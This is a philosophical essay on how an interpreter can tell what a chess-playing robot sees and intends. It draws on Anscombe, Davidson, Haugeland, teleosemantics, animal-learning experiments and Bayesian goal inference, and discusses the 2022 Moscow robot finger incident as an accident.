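Suppose someone swaps Black's queen on d8 and bishop on c8 unnoticed. Gambit would still register a black piece on each square. *End-to-End Chess Recognition* (2023) points out that Gambit and other early chess robots missed such swaps because they relied on the positions and colours of the pieces and assumed that their previous record was correct. The robot's later moves would make sense for a board with the queen still on d8, but look careless on the real one. For example, it might leave a knight where the real queen can take it, and guard a pawn against a queen on d8, where the bishop now stands.

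The interpreter can therefore say that the robot has misidentified two pieces. She is changing the description of the input after the robot has behaved oddly, which a fixed scheme seems to rule out. But she changes it only once, and the new description commits her to predictions about every later move that depends on those two pieces, so she is wrong if the robot starts avoiding the real queen.

The exchange also differs from the trick with the ball and the cups, in which the camera received the same images as it would have from an honest move. Here the camera's images of a queen and a bishop differ, but the robot doesn't use the difference. The interpreter therefore has to find out which differences in the images affect the arm's movements, as well as what the camera received.

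When the robot drops a piece, the interpreter needs evidence beyond the position on the board. Suppose the arm is carrying the bishop from f1 to c4 but drops it, and it lands upright on d3. Bishop to d3 is a legal move, though slightly clumsy because it blocks a pawn, so an interpreter who looks only at the board will write down the wrong move. If she watches the arm, she may see it continue to c4 and open its gripper over the empty square. On a later turn, it may reach for the bishop on c4 and close on nothing. Gambit checks the board after its own moves, and if it detects an error, it pauses the game and asks for help. This is also what one would expect if it had been aiming for another square.

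Slips like these are common enough to affect the argument from legal moves. The best policy Kripner and Straka tested on the real arm moved the king successfully in 18 of 25 trials. At that success rate, a perfect chess player would complete ten moves in a row without a mishap less than 4% of the time. The real figure might well be lower, since a full board leaves less room for the gripper. An interpreter who counted every mishap as an illegal move would conclude that a grandmaster using this arm did not know the rules. She has to separate out the slips first by looking at the arm's movement, because if she calls a move a slip merely because it was illegal, no move can count as evidence that the robot doesn't know the rules.

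The robot can make a bad move even when it sees the position correctly and its machinery works. For example, it may set its queen down neatly where a pawn can take it, return to rest, and play on from the correct position after losing the queen. As Haugeland says, a chess computer can follow its rules of thumb perfectly and still make plenty of mistakes in the game, because the rules are clumsy. To rule out a camera problem, the interpreter can set up the same position with a different chess set and better lighting. If the robot gives up its queen again, the fault is probably in its judgement.

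In the fourth case, the arm knocks over the chess clock on its way back from the edge of the board. The interpreter can leave this out of the transcript because the fall doesn't depend on anything in the game. That it doesn't fit her interpretation would not be reason enough. The clock falls whenever the arm comes back from there, whatever piece it has moved and whoever is winning. She can therefore say that the robot moved its rook on purpose and knocked over the clock by accident, although the arm made only one movement. If the clock fell only when the robot was about to run out of time, she would have to include the fall in the transcript.

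### From the chessboard to the kitchen

Much of this is possible because chess has three properties that Haugeland says it shares with other formal games. It is self-contained, so nothing outside the game affects whether a move is legal. It is definite, since a piece is either on a square or not. And a player can check any move by looking at a limited number of things. The rules also define the goal, checkmate, exactly. Kripner and Straka had to supply some of the definiteness themselves with their rule about the centre of the king, but a person watching the arm could then grade every trial.

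Now suppose the same kind of arm is tidying a kitchen. It takes a mug from the table and puts it in the cupboard. This makes sense if the mug is clean, and less sense if it is half full of coffee or if its owner has left it out for a guest. Nothing in the kitchen corresponds to the list of 29 legal moves. The robot and the people there don't take turns either, so the interpreter has to decide which of the many earlier events the arm responded to.

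She can still test the robot by leaving the mug on the windowsill, the floor and the stove, and seeing whether it ends up in the cupboard each time. She can even work out a probability. If ten objects each have one proper place out of eight, a robot that put them away at random would get them all right about once in a billion attempts. But she chose the number eight, whereas the chessboard's 64 squares are fixed. She would have got a different answer if she had counted every shelf separately or treated the whole cupboard as one place.

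The four failures are also harder to separate in a kitchen than in chess. A chess robot that knocks over a clock has done something outside the game, but a kitchen robot that knocks over the salt has done its job badly, since keeping things upright is part of tidying. A mug on the wrong shelf might result from a slip, a mistake about whose mug it is, or a different opinion about where mugs belong. To tell which, the interpreter would have to see what the robot does with many other mugs, and might need to know a good deal about the household.

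### The broken finger in Moscow

In July 2022 a chess robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at the Moscow Open. BBC's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open* describes a video of the game in which the robot takes one of the boy's pieces, the boy makes his own move, and the robot grabs his finger. Four adults rush to help him. The Washington Times (2022) adds that the boy had quickly moved a piece onto the square the robot had just cleared, and that the arm reached for the new piece and gripped his finger instead. The adults took about 15 seconds to free the finger. He finished the tournament with it in a cast.

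Sergei Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the boy had rushed and should have given the robot time to respond, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022). Angelova and McCluskey (2022) report in *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* that he also said the robot's operators had apparently overlooked some flaws.

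Several descriptions of the grip are true. The robot closed its gripper over a certain square, it took hold of a finger, and it injured a child. To find out which description, if any, describes something the robot intended, the interpreter has to ask which action would have made sense given what the robot had registered.

The best candidate is "the robot takes hold of a chess piece", even though this description turned out to be false. Such a robot routinely closes its gripper on pieces, and there was a piece on the square. It is less clear why the robot went there at that moment. It may have treated the boy's move as complete and gone to capture the piece that had just arrived. Or it may still have been making its own capture, which takes two trips, and have returned to a square it had left empty. The second explanation accounts for the arm's return, but it accounts less well for the closing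 of the gripper, which should have been holding the robot's own piece by then. In both explanations, the robot has a reason to go to the square that does not involve the finger.

If the robot meant to grip fingers, its arm would follow a finger that moved away, or close on one resting on an empty square. Sergei Smagin, the federation's vice president, said this was the first such incident in the robot's 15 years of playing against people. The federation had rented the robot and had some motive to play the incident down. Still, an opponent's hand comes within reach of the arm at every move, so somebody would have noticed if the robot had been trying to grip fingers.

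To punish the boy for moving out of turn, the robot would have had to register the breach and respond to breaches in some regular way. Some chess machines do this. The 1920 version of El Ajedrecista switched itself off after three illegal moves, as Hackaday reports, and Gambit asks for a correction. But nothing in the accounts of the Moscow game suggests that the robot regularly gripped people who broke the rules.

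The gripper probably stayed shut because the robot registered nothing that distinguished a finger from a piece, so nothing would have triggered it to let go. This looks like the worst thing the robot did. If a man closed his hand on a child's finger by accident and held on for 15 seconds, nobody would go on calling it an accident, because he would have felt the finger, heard the child and known what both meant.

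Gambit's camera does detect a hand above the board, and Gambit then stops updating its record of the position until the hand has gone. "There is a hand over the board" therefore belongs among the descriptions of what Gambit sees, and waiting is a sensible response to it. The pause might not protect a child who reached in after the arm had started moving, because Matuszek and colleagues describe Gambit pausing its reading of the board, not the movement of its arm.

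## Which of many true descriptions gives what the robot sees and intends?

When the robot plays its knight from g1 to f3, its arm moves a piece of wood, moves a knight, attacks a pawn and slightly wears out a motor. All four descriptions are true of the same movement. The interpreter wrote "White's knight goes from g1 to f3" in her transcript and gave the attack on the pawn as the reason. She left out the wood and the motor. She needs some justification for this choice, because a description can be true of what the robot did without describing anything it intended.

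Suppose the robot opens with a pawn to f3, Black replies with a pawn to e5, and the robot then plays a pawn to g4, which lets Black's queen give checkmate from h4. "The robot moved its pawn to g4" and "the robot let Black checkmate it" are both true descriptions of the same action. The robot presumably intended to move the pawn to g4, but unless someone built it to lose, it did not intend to let Black checkmate it. If we replace one true description of an action with another, a report of what the agent did stays true, but a report of what the agent intended can become false. Similarly, the player who takes an undefended bishop, not realizing it is bait, intends to take the bishop but does not intend to take the bait.

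### The man at the pump

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built her book *Intention* (1957) around this fact. In her best-known example, a man is pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house will die if they drink the water. The man is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the household. He is also casting a shadow on a rockery.

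To find out which of these he is doing intentionally, Anscombe asks him "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason. He says he is moving his arm to work the pump, and working the pump to fill the tank. But if she asks why he is casting a shadow on the rockery, he may say he didn't know he was. He is then rejecting the question instead of answering it, so his action is not intentional under that description. The descriptions for which he has an answer form a series, in which he does each thing in order to do the next. Anscombe counts all this as one action, and the last description in the series gives the intention with which he does the rest.

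The man can also reject the question if he knows about the poison but cares only about his wages. Anscombe says that he then fills the tank intentionally but does not intentionally fill it with poisoned water, even though he knows he is doing so. He may be as guilty as the poisoner, but his guilt is a separate matter from what he was trying to do. Similarly, a robot might keep an accurate record of the wear on its motor without intending to wear the motor out.

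In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, the man also alerts a prowler that someone is home. Davidson uses a pair of attitudes to explain the difference between what the man does intentionally and what he does unknowingly. The man favours actions of a certain kind, such as lighting the room, and he believes that his action, described as flipping the switch, is of that kind. He has no such pair of attitudes for alerting the prowler. Davidson adds that the pair has to cause the action, since someone may have an excellent reason for doing something and yet do it for another reason.

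The condition about causes matters for the robot because knight to f3 has more than one purpose. The move attacks the pawn on e5 and helps clear the way for castling, and either purpose would make it reasonable. On Davidson's account, the robot moved in order to attack the pawn only if its information about the pawn helped produce the move.

In a later essay, *Agency* (1971), Davidson separated what people do by mistake from what merely happens to them. An officer who sinks the *Bismarck*, believing it is the *Tirpitz*, does not intend to sink the *Bismarck*. Sinking it is still something he does, because he intends to sink the ship in front of him. By this standard, if the Moscow robot intended to take hold of a chess piece, injuring the boy was something it did but did not intend.

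Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), denied that there is only one action in these cases. He counted a separate action for each property that the agent exemplifies, so flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are two actions. The interpreter still has the same problem on his view, because she must say which of the robot's many actions were intentional.

### When the agent cannot answer

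The chess robot has no voice, so the interpreter cannot ask it why it moved. Anscombe did not think that this would rule out intentions. She describes a cat stalking a bird, crouching and slinking along with its eye fixed on its prey, and observes that we say what the cat is doing in doing these things, just as we do with people. The cat crouches in order to stalk, although it will never tell anyone so. (Davidson came to think that creatures without language have no beliefs or intentions at all.)

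The interpreter can test which of two descriptions gives the robot's intention without asking the robot. Suppose that a movement m ordinarily produces two effects, E and F. She changes the circumstances so that one movement, m′, would produce E without F, and another, m″, would produce F without E. If the robot now makes m′, it was probably aiming at E, and F was a side effect. If it makes m″, the reverse is probably true.

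To test "moves a piece of wood", she can give the robot a plastic set and leave some wooden blocks beside the board. If the arm carries the plastic knight to f3 and ignores the blocks, the robot was not aiming to move wood. A robot that aimed to wear out its motor would wave its arm between moves, but this one rests. If the knight slips from the gripper and the arm goes back for it, the robot had not yet achieved its aim, even though the failed attempt had already worn the motor.

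"Attacks a pawn" is the doubtful description. If Black answers the robot's first move with a pawn to c5 instead of e5, a knight on f3 does not attack that pawn, but strong players very often play the knight there anyway. If the robot also does this, against c5 and nearly everything else, the attack on the pawn explains little, and the interpreter should withdraw the reason she gave. She can still say that the robot intended to move the knight to f3. A few such trials will not always settle the matter, and she may have to compare rival explanations over many games.

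Some pairs of descriptions always apply to the same things. If one counts the squares along the rows from a1, f3 is the twenty-second, so the robot cannot put a knight on f3 without putting it on the twenty-second square. *Representation and aspectual shape* (Shani, 2009) uses a standard philosophical example. The creatures that have hearts are the same ones that have kidneys, but the thought that something has a heart differs from the thought that it has a kidney, because the two thoughts ascribe different properties. With a person, other evidence, such as a remark about blood, can often indicate which thought they have. With the robot, there might be evidence inside the machine, or there might be nothing that makes one description better than the other. The choice matters little here, since both descriptions lead to the same predictions.

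### Seeing a knight and seeing that it is a knight

Perception raises the same problem, and the verb "see" complicates it because it appears in two kinds of report. A dog lying beside the board can see the knight. If the knight is the oldest piece in the set, the dog can also see the oldest piece in the set, although it knows nothing about the ages of chess pieces. Reports of this kind stay true when one description of the thing seen replaces another. "The dog sees that there is a knight on f3" is a different kind of report, and it is false unless the dog knows what a knight is.

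Mulligan (1999), in *Perception, Particulars and Predicates*, treats simple seeing as a distinct kind of mental activity that involves neither judging nor applying concepts. Fred Dretske had defended a similar view in *Seeing and Knowing* (1969). In his account, roughly, a perceiver sees a thing when it looks different to them from its immediate surroundings, even if they believe nothing about it.

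One can also see something *as* a knight when it isn't one, or fail to see a knight as one. Shani mentions the ambiguous drawing that one can see as a duck without seeing it as a rabbit. Anscombe gives another example in *The Intentionality of Sensation* (1965; reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002). A hunter aims at what he takes to be a stag and shoots his father. In one sense he saw his father and aimed at him. In another sense he did neither, because he saw and aimed at a dark shape that he took for a stag.

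Simple seeing doesn't help the interpreter much. The camera's view includes the knight, the scratches on the board and the opponent's wristwatch, and most of this has no effect on the arm. When she uses "Black's pawn goes from e7 to e5" to describe the robot's input, she claims that the robot registered *that* the pawn had gone to e5, or at least registered something as a pawn on e5. That claim could be false even if there was a pawn on e5 and the camera was pointing at it, because the robot might have registered only that something black had appeared on the square.

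### What the frog's eye detects

Philosophers have argued about this difficulty mostly using the example of frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin and colleagues (1959) recorded from fibres in the frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. One type of fibre responded best to a small dark object that entered its field of view and kept moving, and the researchers were tempted to call such fibres "bug perceivers". The frog chooses its food only by size and movement, and will starve surrounded by food that isn't moving.

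In the version that philosophers usually discuss, someone tosses small lead pellets past a frog, which snaps at them and swallows them. If the signal from the frog's eye means that there is a fly, or that there is food, it is false when a pellet goes by. If it means only that something small and dark is moving, it is true and the frog has had bad luck. In an ordinary pond, nearly everything small, dark and moving is both a fly and food, so all three descriptions fit what the frog normally snaps at. The interpreter's rule that a description must be true in ordinary conditions therefore does not determine which one is correct.

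Many philosophers try to settle the question by evolved function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in these theories the content of a mental representation depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, give the example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood because doing so helped ancestors with hearts to survive and reproduce. If the frog's fibres helped its ancestors by responding to flies, then responding to flies is their function and a response to a pellet is a failure, so the theory allows for mistakes, as any account of perception should.

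The ancestral frogs that caught flies were also catching food and small dark moving things. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* gives this ambiguity as the main objection to teleological theories, which on this objection cannot find functions definite enough to fix definite contents. Philosophers who agree that function matters still disagree about the frog. Ruth Millikan looks at what the rest of the animal needs from the signal, which is food, while Karen Neander looks at what the detecting mechanism responds to, which is something small, dark and moving.

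Adams and Maher report a separate objection from Tyler Burge, who argues that we cannot explain accuracy in terms of usefulness because a sensory system may do its evolved job very well while being inaccurate. Suppose one in ten of the specks that pass a frog is a fly, a snap uses one unit of energy, and a fly provides twenty. A frog that snaps at every speck gains 20 − 10 = 10 units per ten specks. A more careful frog snaps only at flies and catches each one it snaps at, but it is so slow that it snaps at only one fly in three. Over the same number of specks, it gains (20 − 1) / 3, or about 6.3 units, on average. Natural selection would favour the first frog, although its signal, if it means "fly", is false nine times out of ten.

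Another proposal is to look at what the system can tell apart. The frog does not distinguish flies from pellets, so one might say that it detects only what they have in common. This proposal credits the frog with nothing beyond its abilities, but it implies that the frog can never be mistaken. Whenever the frog snaps at something new, the interpreter can include the new thing in what the signal means, so that the signal still counts as true.

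The proposal also gives the wrong result for people. In a story by Adams and Maher, a man hunting for scorpions in the desert brings his net down on a plastic one that a student has left under a rock. He cannot tell it from a real scorpion at that moment, but his experience is still inaccurate. The discrimination proposal implies that he correctly perceives something that is either a scorpion or a plastic copy. Given time, he can tell the two apart by picking the thing up and looking. This suggests that the interpreter should consider everything the perceiver can do to check what it has seen, including after the first glance. But this does not change the result for the frog, which swallows the pellet and snaps at the next one.

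A third way to decide is to ask which description best explains why the behaviour succeeds. Frogs do well by snapping because snapping gets them food. They would do equally well if the small dark things were beetles instead of flies, and would soon die if they were all pellets. This favours "food". However, someone who used that description to predict a frog's behaviour would expect the frog to eat a heap of dead flies, when it would actually starve beside them. "Small dark moving thing" explains when a frog snaps, even though "food" better explains why snapping keeps it alive.

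*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites fourteen works, from 1986 to 2018, that try to solve the problem for one theory or another, and says the problem has helped spread the idea that the whole project may be doomed. The problem would be less alarming if the frog's state had no content as precise as these theories require. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, holds that thoughts in general are not very determinate. He made the point about people, and it is easier to accept about frogs. An interpreter could then use "small dark moving thing" to predict the frog's snap and "food" to explain how snapping benefits the frog, without supposing that one of the two must be what the frog really meant.

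The frog is hard to interpret because it either snaps at what it sees or doesn't, so very few observations could separate "fly" from "food". A chess robot that registers a knight can move it, guard it, exchange it for a bishop or avoid a square that it attacks. This gives the interpreter many more chances to find out what the robot has registered.

### Knights or shapes?

A chess knight usually looks like a horse's head, but a piece's type depends on the rules rather than its shape, so players who have lost a knight can use a bottle cap. Gustafsson (2014), writing about Wittgenstein and chess, treats it as a commonplace that some rules are constitutive, meaning that the acts they govern would not be thinkable without them. A robot that responded only to horses' heads would therefore be like the frog, responding to something that normally goes with knights.

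Three robots could identify chess pieces in different ways. The first identifies every piece by its shape on every turn and remembers nothing. The second, like Gambit, detects only where the black and white pieces are and works out their types by following the game from the start. The third does both and compares the results.

| Test | Shapes only | Record only | Both, compared |
|---|---|---|---|
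| A new set with unfamiliar shapes | Misidentifies pieces | Plays normally | Finds that shapes and record disagree |
| Someone secretly swaps a white knight and a white bishop | Plays on from the new position | Plays on from the old position | Finds that no legal move explains the change |
| Someone adds a second white king | Accepts two white kings | Finds an extra white piece | Finds an extra white king |

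The second robot passes the test with the new set only because it ignores shapes. It keeps track of the knights but can't recognise one, so if someone set up a position from the middle of a game, it would not know which pieces were the knights. The first robot could manage that position if it knew the set, so neither test is good evidence by itself.

The third robot has to decide what it means when pieces disagree with the record. With a new set, all four knights have changed in the same way, but they still start on the usual squares and move as knights do, so the robot can sensibly conclude that knights look different today. After the swap, only two pieces disagree with the record, so it can sensibly conclude that someone has interfered. If the robot carries on in the first case and objects in the second, its behaviour depends on the role of the piece as well as its appearance. The interpreter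 then has good grounds for writing "the robot sees that there is a knight on f3".

### Holding the pieces to the rules

Haugeland argues in *Objective Perception* (1996) that this sort of objection is essential. To see chess pieces as chess pieces, a perceiver has to hold them to the standards of the game. He supports this in part, in a passage that Adams and Maher quote, by distinguishing recognising a thing from merely responding to it. One can regard a response as a response to any of several things, as with the frog, whereas what someone recognises is definite. Recognition, unlike a response, can also be wrong. Haugeland thinks these differences are connected, because only a definite object can make a recognition right or wrong.

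Unlike the frog's case, chess has rules that help decide between descriptions. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical essay on Haugeland's book *Having Thought*, explains that Haugeland distinguishes two sorts of skill. Mundane skills include recognising and moving the pieces. Constitutive skills are abilities to tell whether what happens on the board accords with the rules. Suppose a robot reads a piece as a knight, then as a bishop, then as a knight again. The piece might have changed twice, so the readings conflict only because the rules don't let a knight turn into a bishop. Given that rule, the two knight readings count against the bishop reading.

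A little arithmetic shows how much the rule can help. If each reading is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two out of three readings will be correct with probability

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972.

The robot can therefore reduce its error rate from 10% to less than 3% by taking the majority reading, but only if it assumes the piece has stayed the same. A robot that accepted any change would have no reason to think it had ever misread a piece.

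This makes a good case that seeing knights is linked to caring about the rules, but it is less clear how much a perceiver has to do. Gambit refuses to continue after an invalid change, which is a start, but it leaves the correction to its opponent. Haugeland requires commitment, a resolve to find out what went wrong and fix it, or to give up the game if that fails. The third robot could look again, put the pieces back, and stop playing if nothing worked. If that is commitment, an engineer could build it and an interpreter could observe it. If the game must also matter to the robot, an interpreter could not tell from the transcript whether the robot is committed, and Haugeland would need to explain why a player who was bored with chess could not see a knight.

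His condition may also be too strict about who can see what. A child who can pick the knights out of the box but doesn't know how they move seems to see that they are knights. Haugeland could answer that she relies on other people's standards, much as people can talk about elm trees without being able to identify one. More generally, Breed (2020) reports in *Perception and Inference* that Burge objects to theories on which a creature needs sophisticated capacities, such as conceptual ones, before its perception can represent anything.

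Burge's condition is much easier for a robot to meet. According to Adams and Maher, he thinks a sensory state represents something if it comes from a constancy mechanism, which gives a stable response to one feature of the world while the stimulation varies. A person who walks around a square table receives many different images but sees one unchanging shape. A camera system that identified the same carved horse's head from every angle and in any light would have something similar. Adams and Maher deny that this is enough, because they think constancy mechanisms are too similar to mere responses. But even if Burge is right, the mechanism lets the robot represent only the shape. The robot would respond to a horse's head on a keyring as it does to a knight, so the tests with the new set and the swapped piece are still needed.

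*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* raises a different difficulty. On Haugeland's view, changing the constitutive standards changes the game, so the standards can never be mistaken. That is plausible for chess, since a piece that moved differently would not be a knight, but much less plausible elsewhere. If we discovered that all cats had always been robots, we would conclude that we had been wrong about cats, not that there had never been any. Similarly, if a kitchen robot has always treated mugs as things for drinking from and then finds one full of pencils, it should change its view of mugs instead of refusing to count this one as a mug.

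Even in chess, players can break a rule and still be playing the game, although the essay attributes to Haugeland the view that an illegal move is, strictly speaking, impossible. The official rules specify what happens after an illegal move, including a time penalty for the first offence in a standard game. Two beginners may also play on for an hour without noticing that a knight has moved like a bishop. They are still playing chess, and still seeing knights, as long as they would have objected if they had noticed. The interpreter should give the robot the same latitude. She needs to find that it usually objects when it registers a breach, and she can attribute an occasional failure to object to poor eyesight.

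What a robot can see as a knight also limits what it can intend. When the robot that reads only shapes carries a piece to f3, it may intend to move the piece with the horse's head, but it has no way of picking out the knight if the knight lacks that shape or another object shares it. If a bottle cap is standing in for the knight and a horse-headed keyring is beside it, the arm will reach for the keyring.

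## Can rival attributions be tested against behaviour?

People see intentions in moving things so readily that a convincing story about a robot is weak evidence that the story is true. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which cardboard shapes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living things, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, such as one about a man who has arranged to meet a girl and finds that she has brought another man. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, and she eventually called the large triangle "he".

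Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, then asked questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, domineering or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house to get away from the fight or to hide. They agreed less about why the triangles fought. Eighteen thought two men were fighting over a woman, eleven attributed the fight to the large triangle's character, and one thought a mother was punishing her children for coming home late.

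The students' agreement does not make a piece of cardboard aggressive. They may have correctly understood the film-makers, as a theatre audience understands a play, but viewers also found stories that nobody had intended. When a third group of 44 watched the film backwards, all but two again described human actions, although their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle is in jail and the disc has come to kill him.

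The psychologists wanted to know which features of the film prompted the descriptions, not whether the descriptions were correct. They suggested, for example, that people see a fight because the triangles collide suddenly. They used words such as "chases" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. Intentional descriptions can therefore be convenient even when they are false.

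### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists who study animals have a stricter test. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate a standard they proposed in 1990. They would explain an animal's action by its intentions only with experimental evidence that the action resulted from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action would bring it about. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the desire criterion and the belief criterion.

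A rat that presses a lever to get food seems to do so because it is thinking of the food. However, past rewards may have given it a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever, without any thought of food. Both explanations predict that a hungry rat will press, so watching it press does not show which is correct.

To distinguish between the two explanations, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. They then gave an experimental group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. The earned food was sucrose pellets, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, and the experimenters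 created the aversion with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. When they let the rats press the lever again without delivering food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately in the same session.

The control group matters because illness might make any rat press less. Later tests confirmed that the control group's aversion to the free food was about as strong as the experimental group's aversion to the earned food, so only the connection between the lever and the spoiled food can explain the difference in pressing. No food arrived during the test, so a rat could not lose the habit by pressing and tasting a horrible pellet. A mere habit would not have changed when the pellets did, so the rat must have combined two things it had learned separately,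 that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are horrible.

The result does not hold for every rat. *Investigating habits* describes it as a finding about animals whose training has not gone far beyond learning the task. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the change in the food, but rats with 500 did not. Other experimenters have obtained different results after long training. If Adams was right, a rat can start out pressing to get the food and end up pressing out of habit, while its movements look the same to an observer.

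A rat may also fail the test despite having a goal. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of an experimenter who makes hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting this to change how much they want sugar water. The switch affects their pressing only if they have previously had the sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this might conclude that the pressing was unintentional, when the rats merely had not learned what sugar water is worth to them when they are thirsty.

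Passing such a test may be misleading too. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to earn sugar water by performing two actions. Half the rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the reverse. The researchers made eight of the rats ill immediately after a session with sugar water and the other eight six hours later, a delay that in earlier experiments had left the value of the sugar water intact. The next day, with no sugar water available, the first eight performed the second action less than the others did, but they performed the first action just as much. This looks odd, because a rat that no longer wants the sugar water has no reason to start working for it. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again since their illness also cut back on the first action. Balleine and colleagues think the first action depends on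 a value that the rat learns by tasting, while a simpler, conditioned reaction influences the action closest to the reward. If so, an animal may stop working for food linked to illness without reasoning about what the work will bring.

An experimenter tests the belief criterion by changing what the action brings about. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal, and so pecked at the signal. In the next stage the food came only if the bird did not peck. The bird gradually stopped pecking, the food returned, and it started pecking again, going through this cycle twice in forty trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that animals in such experiments might mistakenly believe that their action brings food, because they still get food some of the time. But a pigeon with that belief should peck more after pecking has brought food,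 and this one started again after food had arrived without pecking.

A chess robot that takes an undefended queen might be trying to win, or it might just be collecting pieces. An interpreter can test this by setting up a position in which taking the queen loses the game. Suppose the robot plays White, its king is trapped behind its own pawns, and its rook guards the king's row. The interpreter puts Black's queen where that rook can take it, and a black rook where it can give checkmate on the king's row as soon as White's rook leaves. A robot that is just collecting pieces will take the queen. If the robot has taken every undefended queen so far but leaves this one, it was probably taking them in order to win.

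If the robot takes the queen, its opponent still has to find out whether it noticed the checkmate. She can set up the same threat without offering the queen and see whether the robot keeps its rook in place. As Bennett (1991) says in *How to read minds in behavior*, behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants.

### When a simpler explanation will do

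Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, asks what justifies attributing a goal to an animal. On his account, an animal has a goal G if, whenever it has the information that some action will bring about G, it performs that action, provided that it physically can. The condition about information is essential because, Bennett says, he could arrange for any animal to reach any supposed goal only by lying down and standing up three times in quick succession, and the animal would not do this unless he somehow let it know that this would work. He says that such information is "registered" on the animal, and treats belief as a more demanding kind of registration.

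He requires the goal to cover a class of events that no single mechanical generalization covers. If one mechanical generalization, or perhaps even two or three, covers the same events, we should prefer the mechanical explanation because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely.

In his example, an animal appears to have the goal of escaping from leopards. The simpler explanation is that a certain smell, which a chemist could define without mentioning leopards, triggers a certain muscle movement. If that explains every case, there is no need to mention leopards. An observer therefore needs to see what the animal does when there is evidence of a leopard without the smell, or when the usual movement would not get it away. She may give it several trials to learn. If it still avoids leopards in these cases, she is entitled to say that avoiding leopards is its goal.

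The chess robot does well by this standard. The description "When a dark shape appears on g5, the arm goes from f3 to g5" covers only one capture with one knight. If Black's queen is on another square, a different piece has to take it, with a different movement, and a new chess set changes the image too. These captures have little in common except that each wins the queen. El Ajedrecista does worse, because the few fixed rules inside it cover every move it makes.

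Bennett accepts that every movement of the robot's arm may have a mechanical explanation. A machine that looked up each move in an enormous table (Ned Block imagined one of this kind for conversation) would be mechanical throughout, yet its entries would not add up to a single generalization. But Bennett's standard depends on counting generalizations, and it is not obvious how to count them. The robot's program is also a finite mechanical description that covers every move, and it could be counted as one generalization or as ten thousand. One could reasonably prefer to explain the moves by the goal because the goal is much shorter to state than the program, but then the choice depends on length, and somebody has to say how to measure it.

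Bennett asks for similar evidence when the rival is a simpler intention. Suppose the robot leaves a bishop as bait. One observer says it wants its opponent to take the bishop, and another says it wants its opponent to *believe* that the bishop is undefended. To accept the second claim, Bennett would want to see the robot try to get its opponent to do many different things whose only common feature is that they would suit someone with that belief. The opponent might take the bishop in one position and, in another, attack the bishop instead of a better-defended piece. Even then, the robot might only want its opponent to act as if the bishop were undefended. Bennett doubts that behaviour will often justify attributing such intentions to animals, and a robot that only plays chess has very few ways to show them.

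Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, maintains that nobody can interpret a single episode of behaviour, since a goal explains behaviour only through a pattern. He also rejects the idea that isolated anecdotes about clever behaviour are the best evidence.

### Calculating which goal fits best

When two goals both fit to some extent, the interpreter can calculate how strongly the moves favour one of them. In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed how to infer a person's intentions from their actions by treating the person as a rational planner, as Orseau, McGill and Legg report in *Agents and Devices* (2018). The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

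P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

P(goal) is how probable the goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all the goals must be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the interpreter considers two goals, winning and losing, and sees the robot make three moves. She estimates the probability of each move in the position where the robot made it.

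| | First move | Second move | Third move | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to win | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| Trying to lose | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.000006 |

The three moves are 2,500 times as likely if the robot is trying to win as if it is trying to lose (0.015 / 0.000006). An observer who at first thought the two goals equally likely should now be 99.96% sure that it is trying to win. If she instead had good reason to put the odds at 1,000 to 1 that someone had built it to lose, she should now be only about 71% sure.

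These figures depend on a list of goals that she wrote. Suppose a colleague adds "trying to capture as many pieces as possible", and estimates that a robot with this goal would make the three moves with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. Their product is 0.03, twice the figure for winning. If all three goals start out equally likely, the probability that the robot is trying to win falls from 99.96% to 33%, although it has made no further moves. Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the list, so a poor explanation can look almost certain if the others are worse.

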